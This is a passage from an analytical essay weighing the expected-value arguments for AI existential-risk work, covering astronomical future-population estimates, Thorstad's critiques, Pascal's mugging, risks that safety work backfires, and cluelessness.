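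People can also have motives other than money for overstating the risk. MacAskill wants the world to do much more to prevent extinction even if its probability is low. He points out that people like him would welcome the public thinking the risk was high, whether or not it was, and might overstate the case without realising it.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 1% chance that the danger is real, and then hears an AI company warn of it. If the company would be ten times as likely to give the warning if the danger were real as if it were not, the listener should raise the estimate to about 9%. If the hope of publicity makes the warning nearly as likely without a real danger, so that a real danger makes it only 1.5 times as likely, the listener should raise the estimate to about 1.5%. If the company would say the same thing either way, the listener should stay at 1%.

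Self-interest can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. A warning should lower a listener's estimate below 1% only if companies are more likely to give warnings when the danger isn't real. That might be true if only companies with weak products needed the publicity, but Benthall says the companies' products are taking off. A listener whose 1% estimate came from company warnings should return to whatever they believed before hearing them.

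The mugger's victim has only the mugger's word as evidence. A listener who ignores every AI company and charity still has the estimate of forecasters who doubted the danger, and they put it at about one in 830. These forecasters were not wholly independent, since they had read the advocates' arguments, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Their estimate is much lower than that of AI safety specialists, as one would expect if self-interest inflates the specialists' estimates.

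Outsiders' estimates, however, are mostly of the baseline risk. Many of the figures for what a career or a donation achieves come from people who already favour the work. A charity's self-interest matters most for these figures, because donors have fewer independent estimates to compare with the charity's own.

### Statements against interest

Some people lose something by giving a warning. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, and LaBossiere reports him saying that his colleagues and bosses there were genuinely frightened. His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, and his account is some evidence that they were too. But sincere people can be wrong, and Coxon's former colleagues had all chosen to work at a company whose founders worried about AI.

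Statements by people who stay at AI companies are harder to interpret. In *Import AI 458*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026) writes that commercial and geopolitical rivalries are "drowning out" the dangers to the species, and describes a world without a coordinated slowdown as far from ideal. This reflects badly on an industry that includes his own company. Yet he risks little by saying so, because a slowdown that bound every company would leave Anthropic's position among its rivals much the same. A company that stopped on its own would be more convincing.

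LaBossiere considers whether the industry's leaders are lying, are right, or sincerely believe something false. He notes that even a liar might be telling the truth by accident. He compares the leaders to a neighbour who insists that the project in his house may blow up the street. The other residents would be right to stop him, whatever his motives, unless they knew he was wrong.

AI companies that cite the danger as a reason to let them continue most resemble the mugger, because they ask for support against a threat they are helping to create. They usually argue that someone worse will build the technology if they don't. LaBossiere replies that people could stop everyone from building it, as they have tried to do with chemical and biological weapons, though some have cheated.

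## How many lives are at stake, and whether the case needs the large numbers

An AI catastrophe could kill the 8.2 billion or so people now alive. The far larger figures that Matthews heard at the 2015 conference also count everyone who might live later. Those figures depend on how long humanity lasts, how far it spreads and whether computers can have minds that matter morally.

### Where the astronomical figures come from

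The best-known estimates are Bostrom's. In 2003 he took the supercluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way to contain about 10¹³ stars. With ten billion people around each star, it would hold 10²³ people at a time. If civilisation instead built huge computers around the stars to simulate human minds, about 10³⁸ people could live there every century.

Ten years later he estimated how many people could ever live, counting a life as 100 years:

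| Future | Years of life | Lives |
|---|---|---|
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| Biological humans throughout the reachable universe | 10³⁴ | 10³² |
| Mostly simulated minds | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁵² |

Bostrom used these totals to argue that even a tiny reduction in risk is worth a great deal. If humanity stays on Earth, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 100 million, lives in expectation. Even if the estimate of 10⁵² simulated lives has only a 1% chance of being right, he wrote, cutting the risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

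That multiplication is wrong. A 1% chance of 10⁵² lives is 10⁵⁰ expected lives, and multiplying by the 10⁻²⁰ cut in risk gives 10³⁰. A hundred billion times a billion is only 10²⁰, ten billion times too small. The correction strengthens Bostrom's conclusion, but it also supports Matthews's complaint. If an argument reaches the same conclusion despite an error of that size, its conclusion is very little evidence about whether the inputs are right.

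In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill multiply the number of centuries humanity might last by the number of lives each century could support, using scenarios from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021).

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
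| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

Nobody knows which of these futures will happen, so Greaves and MacAskill average across them. They argue that any reasonable estimate of this average is at least 10²⁴ lives. They also test their conclusions on a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a "restricted" one of 10¹⁴, which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and that digital minds never exist. Newberry estimates about 10³⁰, or 10²⁸ for someone extremely pessimistic about the larger scenarios.

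### A small chance of a huge future

The largest scenarios dominate these averages. A 50% chance that nobody lives in the future only halves the expected number of lives, but a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way with biological humans adds 10³² to it. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of that scenario would contribute 10²⁴, so someone could be almost certain that the galaxy will stay empty and still accept the main estimate.

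Critics who raise the Small Future objection dispute this step. Greaves and MacAskill share some of the concern, and say they include the smaller estimates so that their case doesn't rest entirely on tiny probabilities of speculative futures. They also think space settlement is not very improbable, since there is no known scientific obstacle to it. They ask readers to imagine learning that our descendants had spread across many solar systems, and to compare their surprise with what they would feel if they won the lottery.

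The comparison is a good reason to give at least some settlement of space an ordinary probability, perhaps 1% or 10%, but a weaker reason to give such a probability to the Milky Way scenarios, which require a civilisation that fills the galaxy to capacity and lasts ten trillion years. The restricted estimate requires only ten billion lives a century for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts.

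One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that a high risk of extinction soon strengthens the comparison with Pascal, because it makes humanity less likely to reach the huge future. This isn't much of a problem if humanity faces the danger only once. If humanity has a 1% chance of a huge future after surviving this century, a 50% risk of extinction this century lowers the overall chance to 0.5%. Even a 99% risk leaves a chance of one in 10,000.

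The overall chance is the wrong figure for someone trying to prevent the catastrophe, because their effort matters only if the catastrophe would otherwise have happened, and averting it then restores the full 1% chance. An effort that would avert one in every thousand such catastrophes is worth five times as much when the risk is 50% as when it is 10%.

The commenter is right, however, if the danger returns every century. At a 20% risk per century, humanity's chance of survival is about 11% over ten centuries, one in 70,000 over fifty, and one in five billion over a hundred. Humanity's long-term chance of survival therefore depends heavily on whether a high risk now means a high risk later.

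### When the danger keeps returning

Thorstad's model in *High risk, low reward*, in which every century carries the same risk r, assumes that it does. His formula for the expected number of further centuries comes from adding humanity's chances of surviving one century, two, three and so on:

**(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r**

Now suppose that someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later risks. Their chance of making the difference is f × r. If they do, humanity gets this century and can expect another (1 − r)/r after it, which makes 1/r in total. The expected gain is

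**(f × r) × (1/r) = f**

centuries of human life. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%, because the greater chance of averting a catastrophe exactly offsets the shorter future.

If the effort removes a fixed amount of risk instead of a fixed share, it is less valuable when the risk is high. Removing 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only six months when the risk is 20%.

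Letting each century be more valuable than the last increases the gain, but mainly for people who think the risk is low. These are Thorstad's figures for removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in centuries as valuable as the present one:

| Value of each century | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows steadily | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
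| Grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Grows with the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

A civilisation that spread in every direction at a constant speed might grow with the cube of time. Thorstad concludes on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics that, if growth is steady, anyone who thinks the risk is 100 times higher than he does should be 100 times less enthusiastic about reducing it.

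Defenders can avoid this result if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. The gain falls to 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and to 0.1 if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The one who faces this for a weekend should do almost anything to survive it, while the one who faces it for a year will almost certainly die whatever happens and would do better to enjoy the time left.

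Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass soon. Settling other planets would mainly protect people from natural disasters such as asteroids, and the philosopher Toby Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for the total risk. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence could control all life on Earth and then be defeated by a few colonists on Mars. He is also not convinced that humanity will soon become wise enough to manage new technology, or that richer societies will spend enough on safety.

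But Thorstad sets aside the possibility that matters most for AI, that a well-designed superintelligence might itself end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. He mentions it in a footnote and says it raises too many questions for one paper.

### Smaller estimates of the future

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar criticisms to the published figures. If risks recur, Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is a bigger change than it sounds, because it applies to humanity's chance of surviving all ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk below about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6, a small error). People today have little control over most of those centuries.

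He also criticises estimates that consider one danger and ignore the rest. A programme that prevents a pandemic saves a long future only if nothing else destroys humanity soon afterwards. For example, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three models of biological risk. Under the model with the lowest risk, their $250 billion programme would cost between $31 and $1,600 per year of life saved. With a total risk of 20% per century, the range becomes $12,500 to $625,000. If the programme reduces risk only in this century, the upper figure rises to $3.1 million.

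The same correction reduces the population figures. Greaves and MacAskill's 10¹⁴ lives on Earth become about 10¹³ if the total risk is 0.1% per century, 10¹² if it is 1%, and 40 billion if it is 20%. Their Milky Way scenario still has 4 × 10²⁵ lives at 20%, but only because Thorstad generously assumes that the galaxy is full from the start. If filling it took a thousand centuries, humanity would have about one chance in 10⁹⁷ of surviving that long at that level of risk.

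Thorstad also objects that people don't have as many children as their planet can support. Fertility has fallen below two children per woman in most rich countries, and more money and better technology haven't reversed the trend. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, about three times the number alive today.

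Such a projection may well fail over centuries, as Thorstad acknowledges. It also excludes digital minds, whose numbers wouldn't depend on how many children people wanted. This omission is important for AI risk because AI might create digital minds.

The research programme imagined earlier makes these views easy to compare. It removes a thousandth of a 1% risk, so it has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe.

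| What the catastrophe would destroy | Lives | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8.2 billion | 82,000 |
| People alive today and 30 billion future births | 38 billion | 380,000 |
| Ten billion lives a century, with later risk at 20% | 50 billion | 500,000 |
| Ten billion lives a century, with later risk at 1% | 1 trillion | 10 million |
| Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate | 10¹⁴ | 1 billion |
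| Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁹ |
| Bostrom's estimate for simulated minds | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁷ |

Thorstad's least hopeful assumptions reduce the estimated number of lives saved by many orders of magnitude, but the programme still saves several times as many as it would if only present people counted. His corrections therefore greatly weaken the claim that preventing extinction outweighs everything else, but only slightly weaken the claim that it is worth doing.

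### Replies to Thorstad

One reply on the Effective Altruism Forum is that even a model that is probably right can make little difference to the expected value. Suppose someone is 99% sure of Thorstad's gloomy model, in which the future holds 50 billion lives, and gives a 1% chance to a safe future with 10²⁴ lives. The expected number of lives is then about 10²². To bring it down to near 50 billion, the person would have to consider the safe future almost impossible, not just doubt the arguments for it.

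A commenter raised, and later withdrew, the objection that both sides have to be overconfident about something. Putting the chance of a safe future at one in 10²⁰ sounds absurd, but anyone who puts it at 10% must think that the risk in some distant century will be minute, which may sound just as absurd. The commenter then realised that the risk need only fall in proportion to the number of centuries humanity has survived. That is a natural assumption, because a species that has lasted a million centuries is unlikely to face a high risk in the next one.

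But the withdrawal was too large a concession. Suppose the risk of extinction is one in six this century, one in seven the next, one in eight the century after, and so on. The expected number of centuries humanity survives then has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that it comes to only about 72 over the next billion years. A constant risk of one in six gives five. For the expected number of lives to be astronomical, either the risk has to fall faster or the population has to grow enormously.

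The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) responds to the "three mistakes" in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. He supposes that there is a 10% chance that humanity could make the risk of extinction roughly zero and, if it could, a 10% chance that nothing else kills everyone first. Together, these doubts make preventing a catastrophe 100 times less valuable, and low birth rates might reduce its value by another factor of 100. Neither reduction does much to weaken an argument that starts with 10⁵² lives.

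The reply also works with much smaller numbers. Dividing Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate by 10,000 leaves ten billion lives, slightly more than the number of people alive today. None of the probabilities is Pascalian, although each 10% is a guess.

The blogger then calls 10⁵² an "extreme underestimate" because there might be a one-in-a-trillion chance of a future with unimaginably more minds, or some chance of infinitely many. Here the argument does resemble the mugger's, because the advocate can answer any doubt with a larger possible future, and no evidence about AI could change the result. A reader pointed out that infinite value causes a further problem, because every other action also has some chance of leading to it. Pascal's wager has the same problem, since even going out for a hamburger has some chance of leading to an infinite reward.

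Another reader thought the defence had changed the argument. The original argument was that dangerous technology threatened a future that would otherwise be vast. The new one is that the future will probably be short unless the same technology, used well, removes nearly every other risk and people or machines then multiply. Someone who doubts superintelligence is possible has no reason to accept the new version.

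*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post criticising Thorstad, offers a more specific reply for people who do expect superintelligence. It argues that humanity faces the danger from superintelligent AI only once, not every century. Either superintelligence proves impossible, or it arrives and humanity survives or dies out. If AI poses a one-time risk of 10% and all other risks come to 0.1% a century, humanity could expect about a thousand more centuries after surviving AI. A high p(doom) is then compatible with a long future. Thorstad's model fits better if each new generation of AI, or each technology that AI invents, brings another danger.

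Mathers (2025) asked in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* whether any leading longtermist or organisation had properly answered Thorstad. Participants discussed asteroid monitoring at length, and some considered it a clear case of useful work for the far future. One replied that if AI may soon kill everyone, asteroid monitoring protects a much shorter future than its supporters assume. Mathers also observed that Thorstad had looked for errors that make the future seem too large and might have missed some that make it seem too small. He raised the possibility that AI safety work is justified by its benefits to people alive today, even without counting future generations.

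### Counting only people now alive

The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes that calculation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026). In the summer of 2026, Jacob Tsimerman announced just after receiving the Fields Medal that he would give up mathematical research for AI safety. He then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and invited Gowers, also a Fields medallist, to join its advisory panel. Gowers accepted although he didn't know how worried to be. He reasoned that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

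The sum is right if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, since a thousandth of 8.2 billion is 8.2 million. But that is a lot of risk for a group of mathematicians to remove, and the sceptical forecasters of 2023 would consider it five-sixths of the total, which they put at 0.12%. If 0.1% means a thousandth of a 1% risk, the mathematicians would save 82,000 lives, the same number as the imagined programme. Gowers doesn't claim they can achieve either reduction. Tsimerman himself thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more.

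How much the case for reducing a risk depends on future people varies with the risk. Greaves and MacAskill estimate what spending on three of them would achieve, and one can redo their sums for the present population:

| Work | Cost per life, present people only | Cost per life, if 10¹⁴ lives are at stake |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $12,000 | $1 |
| Completed asteroid survey | $24 million | $2,000 |
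| Protection against pandemics | $67 million | $5,000 |

The calculation assumes that saving a life with bednets costs $4,000. For asteroids and pandemics, it needs the large numbers, at least if it counts only disasters that cause extinction. Preventing a smaller pandemic would also save many lives.

The case for AI safety depends much less on the large numbers. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% risk of catastrophe this century and that $1 billion of well-chosen work would avert 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. This implies a cost of $12,000 per life saved, which is about 800 times less than the $10 million at which American policymakers value a life, but three times the cost of saving one with bednets. If the risk is 1% and the same money still averts 1% of catastrophes, AI safety saves a life for about $1,200 and becomes the better choice. But no hard data support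 the assumption about what $1 billion can do, and if it is ten times too optimistic, bednets are again the better choice.

On this way of counting, the choice between AI safety and bednets depends on ordinary disagreements about risk and cost, so neither advocates nor critics of AI safety can settle it by appealing to how large or how speculative the future is. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts that some efforts to prevent extinction may be worth their cost for people alive today, and says that his arguments do little to challenge them.

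The calculation treats everyone now alive as having a whole life to lose, but most of them would die of something else within a few decades. A catastrophe in 2080 would kill fewer of the people alive today, although it would also kill people born in the meantime. Someone who cares only about people already born should give less weight to later catastrophes.

The result is more modest for an individual. If 1,000 people contribute equally to the imagined programme, each saves 82 lives in expectation. At $4,000 a life, a donor could save as many by giving about $328,000 to pay for bednets. Spread over 40 years, that is $8,200 a year, which many well-paid people could afford without changing jobs. With the sceptics' baseline risk of 0.12%, each worker saves about ten lives in expectation, which a donor could match by giving about $1,000 a year over the same period.

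The worker's 82 lives are also an average over two outcomes. The worker has a one in 100 million chance of averting the deaths of 8.2 billion people and will otherwise save nobody, whereas the donor can be fairly confident of saving about 82 people. Leaving out future generations removes the speculation about galaxies and digital minds, but the worker's chance of averting those deaths is still one in 100 million.

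## Opposite scenarios and rival claims to vast stakes

The research programme in the earlier examples has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is worth 82,000 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. But that calculation leaves out the outcomes in which the programme causes a catastrophe or delays something good. Critics of Pascal's wager have found a similar gap in his table of outcomes.

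### Many gods and many muggers

Pascal's table contains only one God. According to the many-gods objection, it should also include gods who reward different conduct, such as one who punishes everyone who wagers for Pascal's God and rewards those who don't. Each choice then has some chance of an infinite reward and some chance of an infinite loss, so comparing expected values can't rank them. This is true even if Pascal's God is a million times more likely than his rival, because an infinite reward or loss multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite.

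The payoffs in a mugging are finite, so the relative probabilities matter. In Bostrom's dialogue, the mugger has one chance in 10¹⁶ of delivering 10¹⁸ happy days, and the wallet is worth one day. Suppose another magician might deliver 10¹⁸ happy days only if Pascal refuses. Pascal should then keep his wallet if the chance of this is at least 99% as large as the chance that the mugger delivers. This threshold moves closer to 100% as the promised payoffs grow. If both offer 10²⁰ days, the second magician's chance has to be at least 99.99% as large as the mugger's.

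The philosophers Hiller and Hasan argue in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023) that rival muggers solve the problem, which Yudkowsky denied in his original post. In their continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal first tries lowering the probability as the offer grows. He gives a promise of x days a chance of 1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), so no promise is ever worth more than a millionth of a day. He also guesses that the mugger has a 1/2ˣ chance of promising x days. The mugger then introduces his Boss, who guarantees that 2ˣ colleagues will silently make the same promise. The extra muggers cancel out the 1/2ˣ chance, so each large promise adds nearly a millionth of a day to the total. There are infinitely many possible promises, so the total has no limit. Pascal could choose a probability that falls faster, but his only reason would be to keep his wallet.

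A stranger then points to the other people in the alley. One of them might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss precisely because he turned the mugger down. Hiller and Hasan conclude that Pascal may leave the mugger's offer out of his calculation under these conditions:

- The offer has just entered his calculation, and he has so far left out contrary possibilities that depend on refusing.
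- Each unlikely payoff from accepting has a counterpart, with the same probability and the same value, among the unlikely payoffs from refusing.
- The match holds on Pascal's own evidence, whatever the chances may be in some objective sense.

Pascal's wallet might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if he hands it over, or fly into his own sink if he keeps it. He has no reason to think either is more likely, so the two possibilities cancel out, regardless of how small their probabilities are.

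The mugger says he has at least given his word. Hiller and Hasan answer that someone who could grant quadrillions of happy days would hardly need 10 livres, so the attempted mugging is evidence against the powers he claims. This is a good reason not to count his word in his favour, but a weaker reason to think that the rival chances match to within 1%, let alone 0.01%, and the argument needs a match that close.

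Hiller and Hasan don't think people can ignore small risks in general. A single car journey has a slight chance of making climate change worse and a slight chance of making it better, but harm is more likely, so a driver should count that risk. However, they think at least some of the tiny risks to future people that longtermists worry about have counterparts that cancel them.

The case for the research programme doesn't meet their second condition. To cancel the programme's benefits exactly, a critic would need a catastrophe that happens only if the programme exists, with the same probability and stakes as the one it might prevent. People have described several ways the programme could cause a catastrophe. But each involves its own mechanism and evidence, so critics have to estimate both the harm and the benefits and can't simply pair them off as they can two flying wallets.

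### Work that does harm

The backfire risk is the probability that an action meant to prevent a catastrophe causes one. The programme has 10 chances in a million of preventing a catastrophe. If it also has 9 chances in a million of causing one, the net reduction in risk is only 1 in a million.

| Chance of causing a catastrophe | Net reduction in risk | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 in a million | 82,000 |
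| 5 in a million | 5 in a million | 41,000 |
| 9 in a million | 1 in a million | 8,200 |
| 11 in a million | −1 in a million | −8,200 |

A small error can erase the expected gain in the third row, which falls to zero if the true chance of helping is 9 in a million instead of 10. Counting future generations doesn't help anyone decide which row is right. With 10²⁴ lives at stake, the third row gives an expected gain of 10¹⁸ lives and the last row gives an expected loss of 10¹⁸.

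Safety research can do harm by speeding up AI. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, notes that people once had this worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. They now have the same worry about research into how models work internally and tests of what models can do. Schmied adds that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

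Safety research can also bring forward the release of a dangerous system by making it somewhat safer. The forum post *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that developers will accept more risk than is good for society, because they would bear only part of the harm from extinction. Suppose a company will release a system only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is below 10%. It holds back a system with a 15% risk until safety research lowers the risk to 9%. The company then releases the system, and the world faces a 9% risk that it would otherwise have avoided, at least for a while. Wei Dai applies this argument to safety problems that executives and officials easily understand, in a passage reproduced in *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks about backfire. They would hold a system back until those problems were solved, so solving them leaves less time to work on the obscure ones.

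The effect on competition is less clear. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that without government enforcement, only cautious companies will adopt new safeguards, which will slow them down and help reckless ones. Schmied thinks events have somewhat contradicted this argument, because Anthropic, which he counts among the safety-minded companies, has taken the lead.

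The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a more general argument in *AI Safety* (2024), using the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall further and might die instead of breaking a few bones. Similarly, if AI is certain to fail at some point, and its failures get worse as it grows more powerful, then safety measures that postpone the first failure make that failure worse.

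They present this as a puzzle because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion looks highly implausible. They doubt that safety might improve fast enough to prevent the failure altogether. They argue that safety depends on fallible people and gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while even random use of great power does damage. But a mild early failure helps only if people learn from it or stop. Refusing the climber chalk only postpones her fatal fall if she breaks an ankle, recovers and starts again.

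Political work can reduce one danger while increasing another. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said in one of the interviews in *Quotes* that a few AI companies would be easier to coordinate and regulate than many, but would leave a very powerful technology in very few hands. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, observed that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in two. A hypothetical policy might halve this risk but add one percentage point to the risk of an equally bad permanent dictatorship. It would reduce the overall danger if the chance of losing control were one in two, because it would remove 25 percentage points of risk, but increase it if the chance were one in 1,000, because it would remove only 0.05 points. The benefits of such a policy are therefore more likely to outweigh its side effects when p(doom)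 is high.

Schmied quotes Karnofsky, who does AI safety work himself, as saying the odds that such work does more good than harm are "worse than 51/49". The worked example is more optimistic, since 10 chances in a million of helping against 9 of harming is about 53 to 47. At 51 to 49, with the total chance of having either effect still 19 in a million, the programme would save about 3,100 lives in expectation, or about three for each of its 1,000 workers. Schmied guesses there is a 60% chance that AI safety work so far has done more good than harm, though he says he hasn't properly considered the question and could easily change his mind.

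These figures are judgements about the whole field, and a list of possible harms doesn't show how likely any of them is. The harms also vary between projects, so a donor can avoid research that mostly makes models more capable. But the objection is serious for people who rely on a small chance of making the difference, because an equally small chance of backfiring would cancel it. The objection is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that no individual can affect the outcome, since anyone who thinks a programme could easily cause a catastrophe must think it has a good deal of influence.

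### Forfeited benefits and bad futures

A programme that never causes a catastrophe could still do harm by delaying something valuable. In a comment on Schmied's post, Jamie Harris suggests that AI might be very beneficial and its dangers easy to overcome. In that case, safety work may have delayed the benefits, made them less likely to arrive at all, or drawn money and talent from better uses. Schmied replies that a delay hardly matters to someone who cares about the very long run, and that permanent stagnation is unlikely because groups that want growth will eventually prevail.

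Delay matters much more to someone who counts only people alive today. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to six million more deaths. A one-year pause would therefore have to save more than six million lives in expectation to be worthwhile. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 8.2 million, but lowering it by half as much would save only 4.1 million.

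AI might also protect humanity from other dangers, as Leben suggested. If those dangers carried a 1% risk of extinction per century and AI would remove them all, a ten-year delay would lower humanity's chance of survival by about 0.1 percentage points. But a critic can't count both the harm of delaying AI and the harm of speeding it up against the same project, because a project that speeds AI up also brings its benefits sooner.

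The paper *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) questions whether humanity's survival would be good in the long run. Estimates of astronomical stakes usually assume that people will have good lives for millions or billions of years. Yet the accuracy of experts' political forecasts declines towards chance within about five years, and some demographers think population forecasts shouldn't extend beyond about thirty. If we are completely ignorant of what life will be like in the long-term future, every good future has an equally likely bad counterpart, so the expected value of that future is zero. The value of preventing extinction then comes only from saving the lives of people today. On this assumption, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion programme against biological threats costs more per year of life than GiveWell's recommended charities on five of six estimates.

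But a conclusion based on complete ignorance is sensitive to small changes in confidence. The paper finds that someone who is 50.1% confident that the future will be good, and expects it to contain 10¹⁶ years of life, should prefer the biological programme on four of the six estimates. By the same arithmetic, someone who is 49.9% confident should think that preventing extinction does enormous harm. No evidence about life a million years from now could justify choosing one of these figures over the other. Here astronomical stakes do produce the problem Yudkowsky feared in the mugging, because a slight imbalance in the probabilities determines the conclusion.

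*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a more extreme case. Suppose the value of the future has an upper limit, which a happy civilisation around one star would nearly reach, but no lower limit. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so survival is bad in expectation if the chance that someone fills them all with suffering is greater than one in 10²². The paper raises this as a problem for people who defend the priority of existential risk by putting an upper limit on value. It is also a Pascalian argument for extinction, and advocates of AI safety who rely on equally tiny chances of a wonderful future can hardly dismiss it as absurd.

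AI risk is less exposed to these doubts than asteroid risk. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a civilisation run by AI could last a very long time without humans, so work on AI can improve the future even if human survival has no value in itself. This argument requires that people would run the future better than AI would, and Schmied considers it possible that a takeover by humans would be worse than one by AI. Someone who counts only people alive today avoids most of the difficulty, because a catastrophe would kill them regardless of what happens in the distant future.

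### Other causes with the same stakes

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb he called Maxipok: people who want to do the most good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that other work can affect an equally vast future. Its main example is a choice about whether to have a strong world government. Without one, terrorists have a 1% chance of using biological weapons to kill everyone this century. A world government would remove that risk but would make civilisation 5% less valuable for ever, by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control.

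If the value of a surviving civilisation is 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the world government and 0.95 with it. Maxipok still favours the world government because it counts only the 1% chance that civilisation does not survive.

Maxipok would be sound if almost every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, since the only thing worth changing would then be the chance of getting a good one. The paper gives reasons to doubt this. A permanent dictator could make the future anything from terrible to excellent, and groups with different values might divide the galaxy between them. The paper also answers the objection that only extinction has lasting effects. An AI that enforced a constitution could copy itself exactly and check the copies against the original, so the constitution might never change. According to the paper, such a lock-in is at least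 as likely this century as extinction.

Suppose a campaign has one chance in 10,000 of making the whole future 20% better. Its expected value is 0.00002 of the future's value, twice the research programme's 0.00001. The ratio is the same whether the future contains 10¹⁴ lives or 10⁵², because both expected values are multiplied by the same number of lives, as they are when comparing AI research with asteroid defence.

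However, a rival cause differs from a rival god. Campaigning for better institutions doesn't undo the research programme's work, so a donor has reason to compare the two but not to ignore either. Many of the paper's rival causes also concern AI, including who controls it, what values it has and how the law treats digital minds.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Cluelessness is the inability to say whether an action's overall long-run effects are good or bad. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes a harmless kind, which she calls simple, from a troubling one. An example of the simple kind is helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds and so changes which children they conceive, and one of those children might have a murderous dictator as a descendant.

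Such effects cancel out in expectation, even though their actual total can be large. If an action has 10,000 side effects, each one unit in size and as likely to be good as bad, the total will on average be about 80 units away from zero, easily enough to outweigh one safe crossing. But for every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does. A decision-maker can therefore ignore these effects, for much the same reason that Hiller and Hasan's Pascal can ignore the mugger.

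Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons to expect one action to have better long-run effects than another, real reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is bednets, which the earlier comparisons treated as the safe choice. Saving children affects the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so nobody can assume they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a later reply, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails and that even the simple cases are a problem.

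The possibility that AI safety work backfires is a clear case of complex cluelessness. Greaves suggests that people facing such cases may need to consider a range of probabilities instead of one. If the programme's chance of helping and its chance of harming could each reasonably be anywhere from 5 to 15 in a million, its net effect lies between saving 82,000 lives and losing 82,000. Under one rule Greaves considers, an action is permissible unless some alternative does better on every probability in the range. Joining the programme and staying out would then both be permissible.

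DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, goes further and argues that people can't give probabilities to many of the futures their actions might lead to, because they can't conceive of them. In a later summary, *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) rejects the common answer that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad and therefore cancel. He replies that not knowing whether the effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance. When people discover a new way for safety work to backfire, for example, they should also revise their view of what else they may have missed. He concludes that anyone who counts all consequences equally, however distant, has no justification for preferring any action to any other.

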